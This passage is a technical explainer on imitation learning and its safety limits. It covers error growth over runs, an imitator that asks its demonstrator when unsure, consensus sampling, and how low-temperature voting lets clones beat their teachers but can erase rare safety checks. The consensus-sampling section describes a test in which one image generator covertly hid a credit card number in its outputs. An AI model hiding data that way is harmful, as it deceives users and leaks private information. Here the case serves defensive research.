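Without a cap on the loss, the inequality doesn't limit how much worse the copy can do than its teacher. If heads causes a loss of $M$, the copied coin loses $0.005M$ on average and the teacher loses nothing, however large $M$ is. A very high cap gives a limit too weak to be of much use. If the worst outcome is the death of eight billion people, a distance of one in a million still permits an expected loss of 8,000 lives.

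Total variation also treats a rise in an event's probability from 1% to 2% like a rise from zero to 1%. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda argue that the rise from zero should worry us much more. People put up with many bad events that happen one time in ten, but they keep most devastating ones below 1%. If a demonstrator never causes an event, the demonstrator may have a very good reason to avoid it. Total variation is therefore suitable for stated objectives with a fixed range, such as the result of a chess game, but much less suitable for hidden loss, because a copy can score almost exactly what its teachers score and still have no useful limit on the harm it does.

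### How errors build up over a run

If a program trained to copy a good driver drifts towards the edge of the road, it sees views that the driver's records hardly contain, so it has little guidance on how to steer back. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting upper bound on how much worse the learner can do than its teacher grows with the square of the length of the run.

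Let $T$ be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Suppose the learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the situations its teacher visits. The learner's total cost $J(\hat\pi)$ and the teacher's total cost $J(\pi^*)$ then satisfy

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. If the learner's error rate is $\varepsilon$ per step, the chance that its first error comes at step $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If it never recovers, its loss is $T-t+1$, one for each remaining step. Weighting each loss by its probability and adding them up gives the third column below, for an error rate of one in 1,000.

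| Steps in the run | Extra cost if the learner recovers at once | Extra cost if it never recovers | Limit $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

One factor of $T$ comes from the chance of going wrong somewhere in a run, which is at most $T\varepsilon$, and the other comes from the loss on a run that goes wrong, which is at most $T$.

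Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that quadratic growth does occur on some tasks, and propose a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, the teacher supplies the right action for each situation the learner reaches, and the engineer adds these answers to the data and retrains. This gives the learner examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. If it still errs at rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations it reaches, and one error adds at most $u$ to the cost when the teacher takes over afterwards, its total extra cost over $T$ steps is at most $uT\varepsilon$. On a task where the teacher can recover from an error within a few steps, $u$ stays small however long the run is. But the teacher has to be available throughout training.

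### When length stops mattering

Foster and colleagues showed that plain behavioural cloning can avoid both factors of $T$. In the coin example, suppose the teacher supplies 1,000 runs of $T$ tosses, all tails. If the learner assumes that every toss uses the same coin, Laplace's rule gives heads a chance of about $1/(1000\,T)$ on each toss. The chance of any heads in a new run is then about 1 in 1,000, whatever $T$ is, because longer runs give the learner more evidence as well as more chances to err. If the learner instead estimates a separate coin for each step, each estimate uses only 1,000 tosses, so the chance of any heads in a run of modest length is about $T$ times as large.

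Their theorem generalises this. Summed over a run, the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gives to the whole run, so minimising it fits the distribution of whole runs. If the teacher always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner's total reward falls short of the teacher's by at most

$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{n},$$

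where $n$ is the number of demonstrated runs, $N$ the number of policies the learner can represent and $R$ the range of total reward. With 10,000 runs, a million policies and 99% confidence, the shortfall is at most 1.5% of $R$, for ten steps or ten thousand.

This requires three conditions. $R$ must not grow with the length of the run. $N$ must not grow much either, which usually means using the same parameters at every step, as language models do. The teacher's policy must also be among those the learner can represent.

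Teachers who vary their actions are harder to copy. The learner's shortfall then shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it can take four times as many runs. If total reward also grows with the length of a run, the number of runs needed can grow with the square of that length, even if the learner can consult the teacher during training. Variation matters here because a pooled policy usually varies even when each teacher is consistent.

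Foster and colleagues gave the learner the same architecture as the teacher in their experiments to satisfy the third condition. The gap between learner and teacher did not grow as the task got longer in simulated walking or the Atari game BeamRider, but it did grow when the task was to close brackets in the right order, where longer strings require a more complex policy.

The third condition is doubtful for language models, since a model of limited size probably can't represent the distribution of all the text on the internet. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that when the condition fails, the error can again depend on the length of the text. Even if the model class contains a good approximation to the teacher, next-token training can select a much worse one, whose squared Hellinger distance from the teacher grows in proportion to length until it reaches a ceiling. Any training objective that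 adds up a separate loss for each token has this problem. Another estimator avoids it but is impractical to compute.

Even where the limit does not depend on length, it is still a multiple of $R$. If hidden loss has no cap, $R$ is not finite, so these results offer no protection against it.

### Continuous actions

A steering angle can take any value in a range, and a learner that is always off by a thousandth of a degree never takes exactly the same action as its teacher. The total variation distance between them is then 1, its maximum, although the two drive almost identically at first. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that, for some tasks, any learner whose actions are a smooth, deterministic function of the situation has a larger error in use than on the teacher's data, by a factor that grows exponentially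 with the length of the run. This can happen even if disturbances die out quickly by themselves and the teacher is also smooth and deterministic.

The proof uses two physical systems, each with its own teacher. The demonstrations don't reveal which system the learner faces, and each teacher's corrections destabilise the other system. Doing nothing would keep both stable but would imitate neither teacher. Whatever policy the learner adopts, small errors grow in at least one of the systems. In a simulation of such a system, a cloned policy eventually strayed further than a controller that applied random inputs.

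More elaborate policies can avoid this result. Simchowitz and colleagues found that executing several predicted actions in a row before taking a new observation reduced the error, as did diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also help. But if the system is unstable by itself, no method that learns only from recorded runs can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case. Ordinary tasks can be much easier than the worst case, as with the walking task of Foster and colleagues, which also had continuous actions.

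### A learner that asks when unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator that avoids actions its demonstrator would never take. The design doesn't assume any limit on how much harm those actions could do. The imitator learns while it acts, in an environment that never resets, and can hand any decision to the demonstrator.

The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the candidates that gave the action a higher probability gain weight. Before each decision, the imitator ranks the candidates by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all those above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept candidates gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose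 with the remaining probability.

Suppose there are three candidates at a crossroads, their weights total 1, and $\alpha = 0.2$. The cutoff is $\alpha$ times the total weight, or 0.2, so candidate C, with a weight of 0.1, drops out.

| | Weight | Left | Right | U-turn | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | |
| Candidate B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | |
| Candidate C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | |
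| Ordinary Bayesian average | | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.11 | |
| Active imitator | | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

If A is the true demonstrator, an imitator that follows the Bayesian average makes a U-turn 11% of the time, though A never does. The active imitator never makes one, because it avoids any action that even one leading candidate would never take.

As long as the true demonstrator is among the leading candidates, the imitator's own probability for an action can't exceed the demonstrator's. If the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose is $\theta$, those choices add at most $\theta$ times the demonstrator's probability, so any action is at most $1+\theta$ times as likely as under the demonstrator. In the example, a left turn becomes 1.4 times as likely as under A, and no action's probability grows by a larger factor. Since $\theta$ is at most 1, any run of $t$ steps is at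 most $2^t$ times as likely as under the demonstrator. One-sided hidden loss over those steps is therefore at most $2^t k$, where $k$ now limits the demonstrator's expected loss over the run. This bound is very loose for long runs, but an ordinary trained copy has no such limit even for one step.

### The theorem and its price

The main theorem concerns longer runs. Let $B$ be any event within the first $t$ steps, and $p$ its probability if the demonstrator acts throughout. The probability that $B$ happens under the imitator, with the true demonstrator always among the leading candidates, is at most

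$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln\dfrac{t^2 s}{27p} - 3\ln\ln\!\left(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}}, \qquad s = m\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

Here $m$ is the number of possible actions and $w$ is the true demonstrator's prior weight. The bound approaches zero as $p$ does, so events that are rare enough under the demonstrator remain rare under the imitator. A companion theorem bounds the divergence of imitator from demonstrator, the direction that ordinary training does not bound, and shows that the average divergence per step tends to zero.

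The limit falls very slowly as $p$ shrinks, though, roughly in proportion to $1/\ln(1/p)^3$. Even for a single step, and with generous assumptions (two actions, a prior weight of one half and $\alpha = 0.1$), the formula gives a value below 1 only if $p$ is below about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. The theorem also doesn't limit average hidden loss by itself. If a harm of size $M$ has probability $k/M$ under the demonstrator, the permitted probability shrinks much more slowly than $M$ grows, so the permitted average loss rises with $M$. The theorem is more useful as evidence that this kind of safety is possible than as a way to calculate a safety margin.

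The guarantee also depends on several assumptions. The true demonstrator must be one of the candidates, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is often unrealistic. The world must respond to an action the same way regardless of who chose it. And $\alpha$ must be well below $w$, although nobody knows $w$ and the theory provides no general way to estimate it. The true demonstrator drops out of the leading group at some point with probability up to $\alpha/w$, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

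Lowering $\alpha$ makes this less likely but lets more candidates veto actions, so the imitator asks more often. The theory ensures that the chance of asking tends towards zero. But its upper bound on the total amount of asking effectively grows with the fourth power of $1/w$, so doubling the number of equally weighted candidates multiplies the bound by about 16.

A toy experiment went much better than this worst case. An imitator chose restaurant features, such as whether to have a Michelin star, for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It had 531,441 candidate models and $\alpha = 10^{-14}$. In 20 trials of 32,768 steps each, it asked the human agent roughly 487 times per trial, or about 4% of the times a client needed a recommendation, and no client quit. With equal prior weights, the theorem's limit on asking is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, far too high to be informative about a trial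 of this length.

The greatest obstacle is computation. The theory allows the candidates to be all programs that run within a certain time, but no computer could track them all. Cohen and colleagues describe a practical approximation as an open question. They suggest that an ensemble, a group of separately trained models, may be a step towards one. But they are reluctant to recommend an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers every important explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour.

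### Agreement among a few models

A workable relative of the active imitator appeared in late 2025. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine $k$ models on the assumption that at least $s$ of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm picks a model at random and draws an answer from it. It then compares the probabilities that all $k$ models give this answer and accepts it with probability

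$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}.$$

The algorithm rarely accepts an answer to which only one model assigns high probability. After $R$ rejections it returns no answer, whereas the active imitator would query its demonstrator.

For any set of harmful answers, known or not, the algorithm's chance of producing one is at most $R$ times the average chance for the $s$ safest models. Like a quantiliser, it limits the likelihood ratio, but relative to those models. In a small test with image generators, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would yield such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no such pictures for 30 prompts, and with $R = 4$ it always produced an image.

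The method needs safe models that often give similar probabilities to the same answers. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap so little, particularly on long texts, that the algorithm would almost always decline to answer. They expect more overlap for yes-or-no decisions and other tightly constrained answers.

Consensus sampling has a further weakness as a substitute for the active imitator, because all its models may be imperfect copies with the same errors. The active imitator's candidates include the true demonstrator, which can block any act a demonstrator would never take. Three models trained on the same text might each give such an act a probability of 1 in 1,000, and consensus sampling would then produce it about that often.

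## Averaging out the teachers' errors

Most differences between a learner and its human teacher make the learner worse, but leaving out the teacher's inconsistency can make it better. A doctor who sees the same X-ray on two days may give two different diagnoses, at least one of which is wrong. A learner that picks up the doctor's usual diagnosis without the fluctuations can make fewer mistakes than the doctor. Psychologists knew of this effect decades before anyone trained a language model.

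### Models of judges

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed data from 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic. The psychologists saw only the patients' scores on the 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Every patient already had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, so Goldberg could check the ratings against it.

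For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression that predicted the psychologist's ratings from a weighted sum of the 11 scores. He did not use the diagnoses to fit it. The method, which psychologists call judgemental bootstrapping, amounts to behavioural cloning with a very simple learner.

Of the 29 models, 25 agreed with the diagnoses better than the psychologists they copied. The average correlation with the diagnoses rose from 0.28 for the psychologists to 0.31 for their models. The best model reached 0.43, compared with 0.39 for the best psychologist, even though it copied the third-best psychologist, whose correlation was 0.36. The advantage was smaller on new patients. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models did better than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

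The lens model equation, which Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, use to compare many studies of this kind, shows where the gain comes from. It splits a judge's accuracy $r_a$, the correlation between judgements and outcomes, into two terms:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

Here $R_e$ measures how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome, $R_s$ how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's judgments, and $G$ how closely the two sums agree. $C$ captures what the judge gets right that no weighted sum can express. A model of the judge is perfectly consistent, so $R_s$ is 1, the second term is zero and the accuracy is $G R_e$.

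For Goldberg's average psychologist, $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ 0.46, $R_s$ 0.77 and $C$ 0.08, which makes the first term 0.24 and the second 0.05. The model's consistency raises the first term by 0.07, to 0.31, but the model lacks the second term, which is 0.05 of real insight. The net gain is therefore small.

Averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient also helped. The averaged ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a model of them did no better (0.33), since averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. But the best psychologist (0.39) still beat the average. Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person but keeps the ones they share. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser, who warned in 1965 that if judges share misconceptions about the evidence, a model of them will weight it wrongly too.

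*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) cast doubt on the idea that these models extract a judge's expertise from the noise. Dawes and Corrigan had built models with random weights, fixing only the sign of each weight so that every cue counted in the sensible direction. Across five datasets, the random models did about as well overall as the models of judges, and models with equal weights did better than either. For example, when students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades, their predictions correlated 0.33 with the real grades. Models of these predictors reached 0.50, random weights 0.51 and equal weights 0.60.

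People choose the cues and the direction in which each one points, and much of the model's remaining accuracy comes from adding the cues consistently. In imitation generally, then, part of a clone's advantage can come from the form of the learner, because a weighted sum can't reproduce most of a judge's quirks, good or bad.

The advantage is also modest. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks and found that the model outperformed its teacher in 42 of them. The correlation rose by 0.07 on average. The gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Correcting for measurement error and similar problems raised the overall estimate to 0.23 on a subset of the data. In 1979 Dawes knew of only one published exception, in which bank loan officers predicted bankruptcies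 with 74% accuracy and their models with 72%. That result reversed when Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios before fitting the models.

### The clean-up effect

Engineers who cloned manual skills in the 1990s found something similar and called it the clean-up effect. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes a 1992 experiment in which three people each flew the same route 30 times in a flight simulator. A program turned each pilot's records into decision trees (nested if-then rules) for the plane's four controls. The engineers then pruned the finer branches step by step until the plane became uncontrollable, and kept the smallest trees that could still fly it.

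The resulting autopilot flew very smoothly. Bain and Sammut think that pruning removed the many stray actions in a human pilot's log, some caused by inconsistency and others by corrections after a brief lapse of attention. Each autopilot copied only one of the three pilots, because their styles differed, so it improved on its teacher without averaging across pilots. However, it had no representation of a goal and could fail completely in situations that its teacher's logs didn't cover.

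In *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (1997), Bratko reports that clones had occasionally surpassed their originals in every domain researchers had tried, including flying, driving cranes and balancing poles. Bratko adds, however, that no method reliably produced a successful clone.

Bratko's own experiment shows how different a successful clone can be from its teacher. A student, Andrej Zalar, learned to bring a simulated cart to the middle of a track while balancing a pole on it. He could only push the cart left or right, always with the same force. He and another student spent about a week trying to write their technique as a program, but none of their programs completed the task. Zalar later gave two ten-second recordings of his own careful driving to a machine learning program, which produced several controllers that worked.

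The clone that Bratko examined did the task "rather well" but in a different style from Zalar. Zalar usually kept pushing in one direction for five to eight of the simulator's time steps. The clone reversed the force about five times as often, which was almost as often as the simulator allowed. Its movements looked more like those of a textbook controller derived from the equations of motion.

One likely reason is that the clone had no memory. It received only the current position and speed of the cart and the pole, whereas Zalar's decisions depended partly on what the pole had just been doing.

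Rapid switching does no harm in a simulator, but on a real cart it could overheat the motor and wear out the gears. The stated objective, a centred cart with an upright pole, does not measure this damage, which would come from the pattern of pushes over time rather than from any single push.

### Temperature as a vote

Pruning removes rare actions while a clone is being built. With a model that gives probabilities, engineers can do the same to a finished copy by lowering its temperature, $\tau$. This raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

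$$\hat f_\tau(a \mid x) = \frac{\hat f(a \mid x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b \hat f(b \mid x)^{1/\tau}}.$$

Suppose that in some chess position 50% of players would move the queen, 30% a rook and 20% a pawn. At $\tau = 1$ the copy keeps these proportions. At $\tau = 0.5$ it squares them and rescales them to add up to 100%, so it moves the queen 65.8% of the time, the rook 23.7% and the pawn 10.5%. At $\tau = 0.1$ it moves the queen 99.4% of the time. As $\tau$ approaches zero, this share approaches 100%.

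This limit is a majority vote, or strictly a plurality vote, since the winning move only needs more support than any other. If each teacher always makes the same move in a given position, the probability the learner copies for a move is the share of teachers who favour it, and the learner plays the move with the largest share. A teacher who varies between moves in effect splits one vote among them.

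Zhang and colleagues define temperature slightly differently, as a softmax over the probabilities, with weights proportional to $e^{\hat f/\tau}$. The limit is the same, but at $\tau = 1$ their formula turns 50%, 30% and 20% into 39%, 32% and 29%. It also gives some probability to moves that no teacher makes, because $e^0 = 1$. The power formula, which is the usual one for language models, keeps those moves at zero.

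A vote is different from an average. Goldberg's regressions produce something close to an average rating, and Cunningham has averages in mind when he lists noise as the first of five ways an imitator can beat people. Averaging works well for ratings and for estimates such as the tower heights, but it can be disastrous for actions. If half of all drivers pass a fallen tree on the left and half on the right, averaging their steering would send the car straight into the tree, while a vote would pick one side.

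### When the vote beats the best teacher

An exact copy only matches its teachers' average score, so any improvement by an otherwise perfect learner must come from the lower temperature. Zhang and colleagues prove three results about when lowering the temperature helps, again assuming unlimited data and a learner that can fit any policy.

Their Proposition 2 is that the learner beats the best teacher at every temperature below some threshold if and only if the rule of always choosing the most probable action does. As the temperature falls, the learner's policy approaches this rule, so its expected reward approaches the rule's reward and, if the rule beats the best teacher, eventually passes that teacher's. The question is therefore whether the vote is usually right.

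Proposition 3 considers a single teacher who picks an action at random with probability $\rho$ and otherwise takes the best one. With ten possible actions and $\rho = 0.3$, the teacher takes the best action 73% of the time and each of the others 3% of the time. At a low enough temperature, the learner almost always takes the best action. The same is true for any $\rho$ below 1. Even a teacher who acts at random 99% of the time takes the best action 10.9% of the time and each of the others 9.9%, though a real learner would need a lot of data to detect the difference.

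In Proposition 4, there are several teachers, each perfect in one field and guessing at random in the others. Suppose there are five fields with one teacher each, ten possible answers to each question, and equal numbers of questions from each field. Each teacher correctly answers all the questions in one field and a tenth of the rest, or 28% overall. On every question, the pooled policy gives the right answer a probability of 28% and each wrong answer 8%, so the vote, which picks the most probable answer, is right every time.

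Both results depend on wrong answers being scattered. Suppose that on every question the four teachers from other fields shared a misconception instead of guessing. The wrong answer would get 80% of the votes and the right one 20%. Each teacher, and an exact copy of them, would be right a fifth of the time, but the vote would always be wrong.

The teachers don't need to be right most of the time. Suppose one archer hits the target with 40% of arrows and misses to the left with the rest, and another also hits with 40% but misses to the right. If we pool an equal number of arrows from each, 40% are hits, 30% miss to the left and 30% miss to the right. A learner that always picks the most common shot therefore hits every time.

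### The chess models

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on games from the website Lichess, which recorded about a billion of them between January and October 2023. They trained three models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each model was a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, and had 50 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

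The models learned to predict the next character in games written as text, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. They could write illegal moves, and a model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. To measure their strength, Zhang and colleagues had each model play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty, whose ratings they had calibrated on Lichess.

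At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The third model also played at around 1500, which was no better than its teachers.

In a blog post about the study, Zhang and colleagues compare the effect to a novice who plays in front of an auditorium full of players rated 1000 and always makes the move that most of them shout out. Each spectator may blunder once or twice in the game, but most of them rarely blunder at the same moment. They write that the study was prompted by an earlier chess model, Maia 1, which had learned from players rated between 1100 and 1200 and played at about 1500.

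Zhang and colleagues then looked for the positions where the lower temperature helped. They took 100 games that the weakest players' model had played at a temperature of 0.001, with about 38 moves per game. For each move, they drew 100 alternatives from the same model at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. The lower temperature raised this chance from 37.8% to 40% on average, but in some positions it added more than five percentage points. At the lower temperature, the model also chose the move Stockfish rated best 30% of the time, up from 23%.

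This pattern fits the explanation that the model avoids blunders. In many positions several moves are about equally good, but in a few, one natural-looking move loses a piece, and avoiding it can decide the game.

The experiment matches the theory less closely than the auditorium example suggests. After about move 15, almost every position is new, so the model has no real votes to count and must predict how players would divide, based on similar positions. It also chooses its move one character at a time. If 30% of players favour one knight move, 30% another knight move and 40% a bishop move, the letter N for "knight" leads with 60%, so the model moves a knight even though the bishop move has the most supporters.

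### Why the strongest teachers gave no gain

Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed to improve because its teachers were too similar. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. On this view, the weaknesses of better players are largely shared gaps in understanding, which a vote does not remove.

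They measured diversity by entropy, which is higher when players spread their choices more evenly over the moves available. Entropy was highest in the games of players rated up to 1000 and lowest in the games of players rated up to 1500, as the explanation requires. But they could measure it only in positions that came up more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle of the game. Entropy also rises when players choose among several good moves, so it is an imperfect measure of scattered mistakes.

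Another explanation also fits the ratings. All three models ended up near 1500, which may be about as well as a network of this size can play without seeing the board. Training a larger network on the same games could test this. If the obstacle is instead a lack of diversity, the larger network should also fail to beat players rated 1500.

An artificial experiment in the paper gives more direct evidence for the role of diversity. Five simulated teachers each used their own distorted version of the correct rule to sort points into ten classes. The learner beat the best teacher when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. This shows that reducing noise helps, but not that the models outperformed their teachers, because nobody tested the people who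 wrote the training text.

The same effect makes a crowd's combined guess more accurate than most of its members' guesses, so the term "transcendence" somewhat overstates it. The model makes its teachers' better moves more reliably than they do, but Zhang and colleagues point out that their results give no evidence that a model can find new solutions beyond a human expert's reach.

### A hundred unreliable sources

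Abreu and colleagues tested the vote, a mechanism they call skill denoising, in a setting where they could control the teachers' errors. They invented a large set of connected facts about fictional people, places and things, so that their language model, GPT-2, could not already have learned them. Then they simulated 100 sources, each with the right answer for a random 20% of the facts and a plausible wrong answer, such as the wrong country, for the rest.

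The model was trained on ten million short texts by these sources. At a temperature of 0, it completed more than 80% of the facts correctly, four times the accuracy of any source. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%, as expected of an exact copy.

On a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 sources give the right answer, while the other 80 split their votes among many wrong ones, so no wrong answer is likely to get 20 votes. If there were only four wrong answers, each would also get about 20 votes, and the right answer would have no advantage.

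The experiment shows that ordinary training on text can produce a model that takes this kind of vote. But Abreu and colleagues made the errors independent by design, so the experiment can't establish how often the vote is right in practice. They note that people who know little about a subject often share misconceptions, and that a majority vote then doesn't reliably help. Some of the team also worked on the chess study, so the result is more an extension of that work than an independent replication.

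### Blunders and shared habits

Learning the teachers' most common action can reduce hidden loss. If most surgeons count their instruments before closing a wound and a few occasionally forget, a learner that takes the most common action counts them every time. This removes the teachers' rare lapses, even those nobody thought to list as harmful. In such cases, the learner outperforms its teachers and is also safer than an exact copy of them.

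However, a harmful habit shared by most teachers becomes universal. Suppose 60% of nurses silence a certain alarm without looking at the patient. An exact copy does this 60% of the time, while a copy at a temperature near zero does it every time, so the average hidden loss from the habit rises by two thirds. The actual harm may rise by more, because the next nurse on a real ward might look at the patient, but no one would on a ward staffed by copies of the majority.

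Lowering the temperature suppresses actions based only on how rare they are, so it removes occasional precautions just as it removes blunders.

### The check that disappears

Suppose technicians carry out a 50-step procedure, and at each step they pause to check their work with probability 0.1, regardless of whether they have checked before. The chance of finishing without a check is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, so about 99.5% of runs include at least one check, and the average run includes five.

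A clone that always takes the most probable action never checks, because carrying on has a 90% probability at every step. It finishes sooner than the technicians usually do, so it outperforms them if the stated objective is speed. It is also about 194 times as likely as they are to complete a run without checking. Sampling at temperatures between zero and one has a smaller effect in the same direction.

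| Temperature | Chance of a check at each step | Runs with at least one check | Likelihood ratio of the unchecked run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact copy) | 10% | 99.5% | 1 |
| 0.75 | 5.1% | 92.6% | 14 |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 45.9% | 105 |
| 0.25 | 0.015% | 0.8% | 193 |
| Near 0 | 0% | 0% | 194 |

The effect on hidden loss depends on how skipped checks cause harm. If each skipped check does a little harm by itself, the clone does 11% more harm than the technicians, because it skips 50 checks per run and they skip 45. If any one check in the run would be enough to catch a dangerous fault, the clone's hidden loss is 194 times that of the technicians.

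Voting on entire runs instead of single steps would not solve the problem, because the most probable run is the one with no checks, even though the technicians produce it only 0.5% of the time. It is nine times as probable as any particular run with one check, such as a run whose only check comes at step 17. Runs with checks make up the other 99.5% only because there are so many different ones.

The risk also depends on whether each person varies from step to step or people differ from one another. Suppose a tenth of the technicians check at every step and the rest never check. The pooled chance of a check at any step is still 10%, but now 90% of runs contain no check. A clone that never checks then makes an unchecked run only 1.1 times as likely as it was among the technicians. An engineer who knows only how often people check at each step can't tell these two cases apart, although one carries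 a far greater risk.

### How far the vote departs from its teachers

For single actions, the departure has a simple limit. Let $D(a)$ be the teachers' pooled probability of an action in some situation and $p$ the probability of their most common action there. At any temperature below 1, the likelihood ratio of an exact copy is

$$\frac{\hat f_\tau(a)}{D(a)} = \frac{D(a)^{1/\tau - 1}}{\sum_b D(b)^{1/\tau}} \;\le\; \frac{p^{\,1/\tau-1}}{p^{\,1/\tau}} = \frac{1}{p}.$$

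The inequality holds because the numerator is largest for the most common action and the sum is at least $p^{1/\tau}$. If more than half of the teachers' choices agree, no action becomes even twice as likely. With $m$ possible actions, $p$ is at least $1/m$, so the ratio never exceeds $m$. If hidden effects can only be harmful, the expected hidden loss from a single decision is therefore at most $k/p$, the same limit as for a quantiliser with $q = p$.

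Over a run, the ratios of the successive actions multiply. The world's responses don't affect the result, because they have the same probabilities for the learner as for its teachers and cancel out. If the most common action has a probability of at least $p$ at every one of $T$ steps, then

$$\frac{\text{learner's probability of the run}}{\text{teachers' probability of the run}} \le \left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{T}.$$

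The checking example reaches this limit, since $(1/0.9)^{50}$ is 194. With 100 steps the ratio would be about 38,000, and with 200 steps about 1.4 billion. The limit on one-sided hidden loss, $k/p^T$, grows just as fast and soon becomes too large to be useful. If hidden effects can also be beneficial, with no limit on the benefit, Carey's theorem rules out a guarantee whenever a temperature below 1 changes the teachers' proportions.

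A large ratio makes a large hidden loss possible but doesn't cause one. Suppose a chess model always plays its teachers' most common move, and they play that move with a probability of 40% on each of 38 turns. The model's sequence of moves is then about $10^{15}$ times as likely as it would be under its teachers, but this harms nobody. The ratio becomes dangerous when the teachers' safety depends on something they do occasionally, at no fixed moment, as in the checking example.

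Lowering the temperature of an exact copy never introduces an action that no teacher takes, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. If the copy is imperfect, lowering the temperature can make such stray actions rarer. The copied coin described earlier lands heads once in 200 tosses, although its teacher never does. At a temperature of 0.5, it lands heads about once in 40,000 tosses, and near zero it almost never does. This works as long as the stray action is not the copy's most probable one, which is harder to ensure in situations that the training data hardly cover.

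Choosing the most common action at each step can still produce a whole run that no teacher would. Suppose eight in ten drivers turn right at a crossroads, and the right turn leads around the block and back to the same crossroads. Drivers reach the crossroads five times on average before they turn left and leave. A clone at a temperature near zero keeps turning right and circles the block indefinitely.

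A vote can also combine choices that no teacher combined. Suppose three doctors treat the same illness: one prescribes drugs A and B, another B and C, and the third A and C. Two of the three doctors prescribe each drug, so a learner that decides on each drug separately will prescribe all three, even if the full combination is toxic and every doctor knew to avoid it. A learner that considers what it has already prescribed will stop at two, because no doctor who prescribes A and B adds C.

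## Choosing which teacher to imitate

As noted earlier, even an exact copy of the pooled policy can outperform every teacher if people supply most of the data on the subjects they know best. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer questions about both fields. Each gets 90% right in their own field and 30% in the other, so on a test with equal numbers of both kinds they both score 60%. If the lawyer wrote 80% of the training answers about law and the cryptographer wrote 80% of those about cryptography, an exact copy scores

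$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78.$$

If each expert writes a share $w$ of the answers in their own field, the copy scores $0.3 + 0.6w$. It beats both experts when $w$ is above one half, and it can't score more than 90%. If the experts write mostly about the field they don't understand, the copy does worse than both.

### What the data must look like

Abreu and colleagues, who call this mechanism skill selection, give a condition for two teachers, $a$ and $b$. Let $g(a \mid x)$ be the share of the data on question $x$ that comes from $a$, and $r_a(x)$ the expected score of $a$ on that question. By their Theorem 2.1, an exact copy can beat both teachers only if

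$$E_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0.$$

The copy differs from $a$ only when it answers as $b$ would, so its advantage over $a$ is the average of $g(b \mid x)(r_b(x) - r_a(x))$. Its advantage over $b$ is the same expression with $a$ and $b$ swapped. Both advantages must be positive for the copy to outperform both teachers, and adding them gives the expression in the theorem. For the lawyer and the cryptographer, each advantage is 0.18 and the sum is 0.36.

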